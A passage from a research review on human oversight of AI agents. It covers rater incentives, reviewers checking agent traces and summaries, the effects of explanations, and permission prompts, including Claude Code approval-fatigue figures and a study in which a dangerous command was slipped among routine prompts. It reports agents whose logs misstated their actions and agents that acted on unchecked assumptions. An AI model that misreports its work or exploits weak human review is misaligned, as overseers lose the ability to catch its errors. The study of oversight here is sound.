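| Menu property | 71% | 59% |

The people who learned the traditional mechanics could follow the procedure but did not see what it meant for their own ranking. Three quarters worked out the result of a ten-application example without a mistake at the first attempt. Yet more than half of the group got all five practical questions about maximising their earnings wrong, and the group scored about the same overall as people who knew almost nothing.

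The two property groups may have done better partly because they practiced in training on questions similar to those in the test. But both groups practiced on nearly the same questions, and the menu group still scored nine points higher than the other, so its wording probably helped.

The descriptions changed behaviour much less than they changed test scores. Gonczarowski and colleagues found that better understanding went with more straightforward play only above a score of roughly 75–80%. Participants who scored below 75% ranked straightforwardly in 46% of rounds, and those who scored higher did so in 83%. In the group given the menu property description, 43% scored above 75%, compared with 5% of those given almost no information. Most people in every group therefore scored in the range where slightly better understanding made no difference to how they played. This is a correlation that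 the researchers had not planned to examine, and attentive people may do better at both the test and the ranking. The menu property description also helped the online participants less than the Cornell students, so it might widen the gap between people who find such rules easy and people who don't.

Hiding a mechanism can therefore preserve or even improve people's understanding of the consequences. The menu property group knew less than the two mechanics groups about how the computer allocated prizes, but they better understood how their own ranking affected what they got.

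### Taking the designer's word for it

Danz and colleagues are uneasy about their own best result, and describe a fully black-box payment rule as "jarring to the general philosophy of incentivized decision making". The participants seem to have minded less. When the experimenters offered the No Information group the exact rule at the end, only one person in 60 asked for it.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) uses the term "intimidation method" for telling people only that honesty maximises their reward. This is the simplest approach if people believe the claim, but it is deceptive if the claim is false. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) likewise notes that experimenters can honestly give such an instruction only if the incentives work that way.

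Designers can also be wrong in good faith. According to Li, the medical matching programme once told applicants that its algorithm made honest ranking their best choice. This was false because that version of the algorithm had hospitals apply to applicants. Google made a similar mistaken claim about its early advertising auctions. Participants could not have discovered either error from the assurances alone.

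Designers can give participants a partial description of the rules, which is more than a bare promise but less than a full explanation. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, your best bid is what the object is worth to you, but to see this you have to think through every bid that others might make. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder is left, you can see that you should stay in while the price is below your value and leave once it is above. Li describes an experiment in which the price matched the theoretical prediction in 76% of the rising auctions and in at most 20% of the sealed-bid ones. Li calls mechanisms like the rising auction obviously strategy-proof: the worst result of playing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Participants can recognise this from a partial description that covers the questions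 they might face, the answers they can give and the outcomes that may follow.

The US Federal Communications Commission used such a mechanism when it bought back broadcasting rights from television stations. It offered each station a falling series of prices, and the station could accept the current offer or quit and stay on the air. The algorithms that set the offers were too complex for most stations to check, but a station could see without understanding them that it should quit once the price fell below what its rights were worth to it. Stations still had to trust the Commission to run the auction as described.

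An overseer of AI may need to judge whether the mechanism is any good, whereas a television station only needs to bid well. Suppose a company pays raters more when they agree with the majority, and most raters prefer the agent that reports removing 214 unused files because its message sounds more finished. A rater who knew the rule could object that it pays less to anyone who spots the problem. A rater who had only been told that honest answers pay best could not, and users of public platforms that hide how they combine votes are in the same position. The experiments also leave out the effect of preference labels on later models. A participant's guess about an urn affected only that participant's pay, but a label can also affect later models, and raters can't learn how from a promise about pay.

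### Paying AI raters by scoring rule

Suppose the company instead asks raters for the probability that an agent's action is faulty, and pays them by the binarized rule. Most actions are sound, so most honest answers will be close to zero, where raters are especially tempted to shade their answers towards the middle. A rater who believes 1% but states 11% raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the action is faulty, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if the action is sound. If the company holds every action rated above 10% for further review, this small adjustment causes a false alarm.

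Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment rule in the instructions, telling people that honesty maximises their expected earnings, and keeping payoff details off the screens where people answer. This lets raters examine the rule if they want to. In Pittsburgh, the Description group's rate of false reports was not significantly different from the No Information group's, which supports the recommendation. Withholding the payoffs altogether may not work for long, because raters who regularly see what their answers earned are in the same position as the Feedback group, whose answers became less accurate within ten rounds.

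Another option is to ask an easier question. Danz and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to find out whether a belief is above some cutoff. The company could offer a choice between winning a prize if the action is faulty and having a 10% chance of the same prize regardless. Anyone who thinks a fault is more than 10% likely should choose the first, and most people can see why, so there is little reason to hide the rule. However, this method gives less precise information about beliefs. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example of a rule that bases payment only on which side of 50% an answer falls. Someone who believes 75% then earns the same by reporting 60%, 75% or 90%.

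Rating an agent's action also takes more effort than reading a number off a screen. Rholes, Wabitsch and colleagues (2024) found that paying for accuracy made people work harder on inflation forecasts and reduced their upward bias by 3.4 percentage points. Paying raters for accuracy may therefore be worthwhile even if showing them the payoffs is not. In Pittsburgh, showing the payoffs did less harm in the later guesses of each round, which required some calculation. In those guesses, 33% of answers in the Information group were far from the correct value, compared with 25–28% in most other groups. None of these experiments tested whether people read a long trace less carefully when they can't see how much they would earn by being careful.

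A scoring rule also needs a correct answer to score against. Check questions and seeded errors provide one for some items, but many preference labels have none. For such cases, economists have developed peer prediction, which scores each person's report against other people's. Honesty typically earns the best score only if the others are honest too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this incentive for honesty also assumes people's gains are proportional to their scores. A bonus for the top tenth of raters violates this assumption, so a middling rater may do better by gambling on unusual answers. A company with such a bonus could not truthfully tell its raters that honesty will earn them the most.

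## Laboratory experiments on summaries, explanations and added effort

In the urn experiments, the screen showed participants everything they needed to answer well. Overseers of AI usually have to find the relevant facts first, in a trace, a file of code or the AI's own account of its work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well reviewers do this, and several tested whether changing the screen helped.

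### What reviewers miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, with 12 participants in each. Its interface lists every action, with screenshots and a summary of each group of actions. The participants all worked at a large technology firm and knew how agents work.

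In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Participants could watch the agent, edit its plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the participant and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

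Most of the mistakes were small steps that looked like all the others. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, while the browser showed two.

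Many participants started from the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked wrong, so they missed any mistakes behind a plausible answer. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. A simpler screen therefore doesn't have to be very good to work as well as the full trace does in practice.

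### Three kinds of summary

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three kinds of summary by hand:

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation summary was a short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The Specification summary had a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet, and a list of assumptions the agent had made along the way.

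Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished runs with each kind of summary. They could also open the full trace. For each kind of summary, two of the agent's answers were wrong and one was right.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
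| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict. The numbers are small. Each summary also came with its own set of tasks, so the mistakes in the Specification tasks may have been easier to spot.

The participants' reasons make the ranking more believable. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. In the invoice example, a flowchart would show the agent searching for the folder's name, finding no mention of it and deleting the folder, each of which is a sensible step. A list of assumptions would have to include the mistaken one, that no code outside the searched folder uses these files.

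The Specification summary did not save effort, however. People took longest with it and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation summary. Some complained that it took facts out of context. People may have caught more errors with it partly because it was awkward and they had to go back to the evidence. If so, a smoother version could lose some of the benefit.

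Participants' preferences were also a poor guide to which displays they thought worked. On average, they ranked the full trace last by preference. But the eight participants who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first, just ahead of the Specification summary.

### Requirements, assumptions and links to detail

For the third study, the researchers kept the full trace and added the best parts of the summaries to it. A reviewer saw a list of requirements, each with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The assumptions were listed below the requirements. Clicking on any item scrolled to the step and screenshot behind it, with the relevant part highlighted, and the interface also linked to the websites. Designs like this, which give people in a hurry a short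 summary and let others reach the details with one click, are the usual proposal for serving both needs.

Twelve new participants each judged four runs with the plain trace and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

| Measure | Plain trace | New interface | Effect size *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
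| Time, all judgments | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all judgments (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size *g* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The intervals are very wide, and all but the last include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on accuracy or time, or with a sizeable effect in either direction. The last interval barely excludes zero, and its lower end is an effect too small to matter.

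The four-point gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that reviewers rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the plain trace and the new interface, a catch rate of 54%. The whole gain came from false alarms (correct answers that reviewers rejected), which fell from two to none. With so few judgments, the true difference in catch rate could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

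With the plain trace, people who accepted an answer reported an average confidence of 5.05 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when they might be mistaken. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. A manager who double-checked the approvals that reviewers felt least sure about would have found a fair number of mistakes with the plain trace, but with the new interface would have done no better than by checking approvals at random. There were only 11 wrong acceptances with each interface, though, so a larger study might well find a smaller change.

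Green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a tick whenever the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the visible ticks could have raised confidence, and one participant said that with the tick the system "just seems like it's 100% confident". The researchers did not test the same interface without ticks, so the highlights, the links or the list of assumptions could equally be responsible.

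The links did bring people to the evidence. Every participant used the text trace at some point, compared with half in the previous study. But they tended to check what was easy to settle, such as a sum or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The links also lead only to what the agent examined. One participant could check individual facts but could not tell whether the search was complete. For the invoices, a link from "no uses found" would open the search of a single folder, and the reviewer would still not know about the other folders.

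The study may have hidden a real difference between the two interfaces, because reviewers had a browser and many did the task themselves, which works equally well with either one. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. An automated version would have to generate the requirements, ticks and highlights, and it would add its own mistakes.

### Programmers and defects that pass the tests

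Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read about it, which ought to make errors easier to find. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry and when the AI had been right before. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some did this deliberately and described it as a matter of discipline, while others realised only when something went wrong. One began to check again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

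The interviewees could also keep busy without evaluating anything. One described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A count of clicks or messages would have made this person look like an attentive overseer.

The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the programmers could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Before handing in a task, they had to make the code pass automatic checks, which they were told covered only basic functionality. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that passed the checks, and in the remaining two it had a visible failure that the checks caught, with a comment explaining it.

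A careful reviewer could have found the silent defects. In one task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes. In another, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for the class times to 75% for the refunds, so the overall rate mostly reflects which defects the researchers chose.

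The logs show how far each attempt got:

| Outcome | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Almost everyone did some checking. The largest group of failures came from checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. Finding the refund defect required entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero, which rerunning the example did not test.

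In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who fixed the defect were only slightly more confident. Seeing their results halfway through the session did not make people's confidence more accurate, but the number of defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. About the same share of people checked beyond the required tests in both halves, but more of them recognised the defect in the second. This improvement probably came partly from learning and partly from suspicion. One participant who had failed a task concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions", which an overseer at work would have less reason to think.

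Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they can be seen doing, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Confidence was a poor indicator of effective oversight, but people's ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better one. Most of those who fixed one silent defect and missed the other felt they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

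The clearest difference was time, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so the figures don't mean that five more minutes of reading would have turned the failures into successes. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a dashboard that treated inactivity as inattention would have wrongly flagged them.

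A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the interviews, which described how a run of successes led people to stop looking.

Everyone in this experiment used the same editor with all of the code in it, so the results show that people can miss errors with the full evidence in front of them, but not whether a shorter display would have helped or hurt. The results also do not isolate the effect of a passing check, because the visible failures differed from the silent ones in the code as well as in the check result. Most of the visible failures were much cruder, such as code that returned nothing.

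### Explanations that are quicker to check than the task

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study by researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft in which an AI's explanations could make people more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was correct. Early results like this were discouraging for designers who might use explanations to keep reviewers from accepting too much.

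The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested why. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos discusses an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's reading of a passage either by doing the reading task themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so people unsurprisingly accepted the AI's answer. Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task, which applies the cost-benefit model of checking to explanations. For example, following a route drawn through a maze is much faster than solving the maze.

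Experiments with language models give mixed results that mostly fit this idea. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with the help of an AI that was often wrong. They saw one of four displays:

| Display | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
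|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of being right | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they did more than make people more likely to agree with it. Judging by the figures, the AI was right on 60% of the questions. Only the group that saw the model's explanations did better than that, and the other three groups would have scored higher by copying the AI's every answer. Removing the explanation to simplify the screen would have lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points.

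Another experiment in the same project suggested the opposite. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself fluently and 37.5% when they saw only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and warned that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. In August 2026 they revised the paper, including its title, and reported that the differences in how many mistakes people caught were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). That is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so explanations may well have done harm in that experiment, but the evidence was weaker than the original title implied.

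SmarterArticles interprets the two results to mean that explanations help or hurt depending on whether the reader can check them. This is plausible for the LSAT, where a reader can check each step of the argument against the passage on the page. It remains an interpretation, since the experiments did not vary how easily people could check the same explanation.

The results are worse when the reader gets only a story. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) ran a large experiment in which a language model explained predictions more or less persuasively. At every level of persuasiveness, the explanations did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone, but they made people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Medicine may have the same problem. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself,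 does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that in a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople, explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

### Screening proposals with and without reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in a real selection process at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 proposals for a health equity challenge should advance to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. GPT-4 generated the reasons together with the recommendation, so they were plausible justifications and did not show how the model had reached it.

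Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Written reasons made no significant difference when the AI's recommendation rested on objective criteria, which concern checkable facts. For recommendations based on subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when reasons were included. Experts responded much as non-experts did.

Following the AI more often is fine if the AI is good. The conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners who saw the AI's verdict, with or without written reasons, did better than those without AI help. The reasons made screeners follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions any further, so the simpler screen with only a verdict was just as good in this task.

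A later version of the work reached a harsher conclusion. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. The problem was mostly with rejections, as screeners who read a persuasive case against a proposal were more likely to turn it down even when an expert panel thought it should advance. The researchers attribute this to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and rightly ignores it. They suggest that screeners read the reasons instead of checking the proposal.

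Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI's verdict in both groups that saw it and 54% in the group that did not. The reasons seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many, so agreement rates alone would not have shown this effect.

The successive versions agree that written reasons raised compliance and did not produce better decisions than the bare verdict. They differ on whether people who saw reasons did better than people without any AI. The first version also found that screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective grounds for rejection were more likely to override it, especially when it gave reasons. This could be consistent with higher compliance overall if a few people use the reasons as a list of things to check while most treat them as a substitute for checking.

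The study judged decisions against those of four experts. A wrongly rejected proposal is one that those experts would have passed, and nobody knows whether it would have improved anyone's health. The result is therefore better evidence about how reasons shift people's judgments than about how many good ideas those reasons lead people to reject.

### Making people slow down

If people accept AI advice to avoid the effort of checking it, a designer can add small obstacles to accepting it. These obstacles, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, make people think about a problem before or while they see the AI's advice. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). According to Communications of the ACM, about 200 people recruited online worked with a simulated AI that sometimes gave deliberately wrong suggestions. The obstacles could be as simple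 as a checklist or a timer that prevented a quick reply. When the AI was wrong, people who faced these obstacles did better than people who saw ordinary explanations.

The participants disliked the obstacles. Those who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most, so a forced pause may give the least help to the overseers who most need it. Similarly, descriptions of ranking rules helped Cornell students more than people recruited online.

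A newer experiment suggests that forcing people to think does not always make an intervention more effective. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from chatbots that steer them towards a particular choice. Without any protection, participants followed the chatbot's recommendation 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When the same kind of warning came with a forcing function, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates. Warnings given in advance cut the rate to about 60%, with or without forcing.

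The best warning made people less compliant, but none of the versions made them better at flagging the manipulation.

Removing friction is one of the main ways to simplify an interface, so these experiments also indicate what a designer may lose by doing it. They provide less evidence about how many people would keep using an interface that demands effort. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that users of consumer software typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, however much it improves their decisions, while doctors and lawyers may put up with more. This is an expert's expectation, which a one-off online task with paid participants can't test.

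### Less effort, more errors found, or more confidence

The interface with requirements and links may have saved effort without improving detection. Reviewers who caught a wrong answer did so about 40 seconds sooner, but the catch rate stayed the same. The time saved would be useful because people could review more items, but the interface also made them surer of the answers they wrongly accepted. The obvious next step would be larger trials of the same interface with and without the ticks.

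The LSAT explanations provide the strongest evidence for better detection. The Specification summary is a promising second, mainly because it lists assumptions, but its advantage comes from only six extra catches on different tasks. Both gave people a specific claim to compare with something else on the screen. The LSAT explanations also added material to the screen, so cutting them to shorten it would have been a mistake.

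Persuasive reasons for a prediction or a verdict mostly made people more likely to agree with it. In the proposal screening and in Marusich and Dhooghe's experiment, leaving them out would have reduced the text on the screen without making decisions worse. Removing text can therefore lower accuracy a great deal or not at all, and the effect seems to depend on whether people use the text to check the AI or to avoid checking it.

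All of these people had agreed to take part and had a set number of items to judge. The experiments therefore did not measure participation, such as whether people would still read the assumptions on the hundredth run or open the screen at all on a busy afternoon.

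## Permission prompts and warnings in products people use

Participants in a laboratory study look at the screen because a researcher asked them to, whereas a permission prompt in a product delays people who are trying to install an app, open a website or finish some code. Companies can count the clicks of millions of users, but clicks don't measure understanding. Two studies of older prompts, on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, measured both what people clicked and what they understood.

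### Android's list of permissions

In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, and people could either accept the whole list or cancel. Large headings such as "Phone calls" grouped the permissions, smaller labels named each one, and tapping a permission opened an explanation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in person.

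About 17% of people in the survey said they looked at the permissions during their latest installation, and about the same share looked in the laboratory. Of the 24 people in the laboratory, 4 looked at the permission list while installing an app, 10 knew about it but ignored it, and 10 had never noticed it. Three of those who ignored it said they used to look, and they had probably grown tired of it because about 90% of apps triggered it.

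The survey also included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) answered all three correctly. An answer with even one missing or extra choice was marked wrong, though about half of all answers included something correct. Many people roughly understood a permission but misjudged how much it allowed.

The headings that group permissions caused some of these mistakes. Permission to place phone calls was listed under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 30 who knew it could place calls. In the laboratory, 29% of people's explanations were too broad, nearly always because of the heading. But the headings shorten the list, since eight permissions may fit under three headings. Felt and colleagues recommended rewording the headings and keeping the grouping.

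Five of the 25 people in the laboratory could describe a time when permissions had put them off an app. Two of these five understood permissions very poorly, and one could not explain any correctly. They had acted cautiously without knowing what they were refusing. Another group of five had paid attention to permissions at some point and explained at least 70% of them correctly. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews. The study tested only one version of the screen, so it can't show whether a longer or shorter list would have worked better.

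### Browser warnings

Browsers show a warning when they can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes Chrome's 2014 redesign, which aimed to help people understand the warning or, failing that, to get them to turn back. The old text said the site's certificate came from an entity the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text said attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. This lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to about seventh. The new layout had a bright blue button for turning back, and people had to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing.

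The researchers tested the text and the layout on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group:

| Text | Layout | Warnings after which people turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Simpler text made almost no difference, but the new layout nearly doubled the share of people who turned back. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the improvement.

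Understanding hardly improved. In a separate survey, 49% of people who saw the new text correctly said that ignoring the warning might let a hacker read their email, compared with 38% for the old text. The question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. With either text, 18% of people who saw a warning for a bank's website correctly said that only their bank statements were at risk. Most thought that everything listed in the question was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

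So only the new layout changed behaviour, though it gave people no more information. The new text slightly improved one kind of understanding. The survey used a plain layout for all the texts, so it could not show whether the new layout also affected understanding. The layout probably had little chance to do so, because Chrome users had been deciding within 2.1 seconds in half of all cases.

Turning back is also not always the right choice. Many warnings come from badly configured websites, and Felt and colleagues could not tell these from attacks using Chrome's records. The new layout may have made people turn back more often from both dangerous sites and harmless ones. That may be acceptable for a browser, but a similar layout on an approval screen could stop a lot of sound work. The researchers also worried that some people might not find the link for continuing and would switch browsers.

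Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a similar redesign for Firefox, with the same two goals and a third, to keep people from switching browsers. Mozilla says it met its goals. In a survey, 22–50% fewer people said they would try to ignore the new warnings, and a live test found no significant harm to usage or retention. These results cover people's intentions and their continued use of Firefox.

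The evidence about understanding comes from a usability test with eight people. Mozilla also found that the word "connection" made people suspect a bad internet connection, so the designers removed it from the headline. A test this small can reveal a misunderstanding, but it can't show how many people understand the new version, and Mozilla reports no comprehension scores.

### What Claude Code users approve

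Anthropic reported in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default, that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Gomes and McPeak cite the same problem as the reason for adding automatic review to Cursor, another coding tool.

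A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because most requests are safe. Suppose 3 requests in 100 should be refused. A perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 3 in 100 at random and missed almost all of the bad ones.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so some skimming may be a sensible way to save attention for risky actions.

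Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more casually.

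Claude Code users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file edits give people the most information, while the prompts they see most often show only a raw command on one line. The higher rejection rate for plans is consistent with more informative screens making people think harder.

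But plans and commands also differ in other ways. Developers see plans less often and usually before work has started, when changes are easy to make. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach or have changed their minds, and rejecting it often just means asking for a better one. Rejecting a plan also doesn't mean they have spotted its dangers. A developer could reject the tidy-up plan over the build settings, approve a revised version and still lose the invoices.

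The 97% figure also excludes every action that people have stopped Claude Code from asking about. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written their own rules to allow certain shell commands automatically. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command.

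People seem to give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is a different form of participation.

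*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to always allow actions. If so, making a prompt too simple can reduce both understanding and participation. But incident reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show whether better prompts would have kept people involved.

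### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

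Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed the same.

The classifier also caught almost every command that the testers caught, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have given a catch rate of 89.6%, barely better than the classifier alone. A person who clicks through every prompt is therefore a poor backup for a classifier, though someone who saw only a few difficult cases might do better.

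The study is good evidence that review can be very weak when dangerous requests are rare, but its exact figures warrant caution. Anthropic makes the product and was about to change its default. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, so they had less reason to check than a developer working on a real project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the study gives a catch rate but no false alarm rate.

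The decline over time fits approval fatigue, but testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early, for example by working faster or having different tasks. They had also just seen 50 harmless requests, which gave them a fairly good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command.

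All the testers saw the same kind of prompt, so the study can't show whether the prompt's simplicity caused the poor results. A longer prompt might have revealed the danger, or people might have stopped reading it even sooner. Finding out would have required showing some testers a more informative prompt and others a simpler one.

### When the prompt contains more

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* made such a comparison on a much smaller scale. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send summary totals to an auditor, but the agent asks to send a file built from raw invoice data. The shortest prompt doesn't indicate that the file came from raw data. The most informative screen quotes the user's original restriction and states where the file's contents came from.

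| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 seconds |

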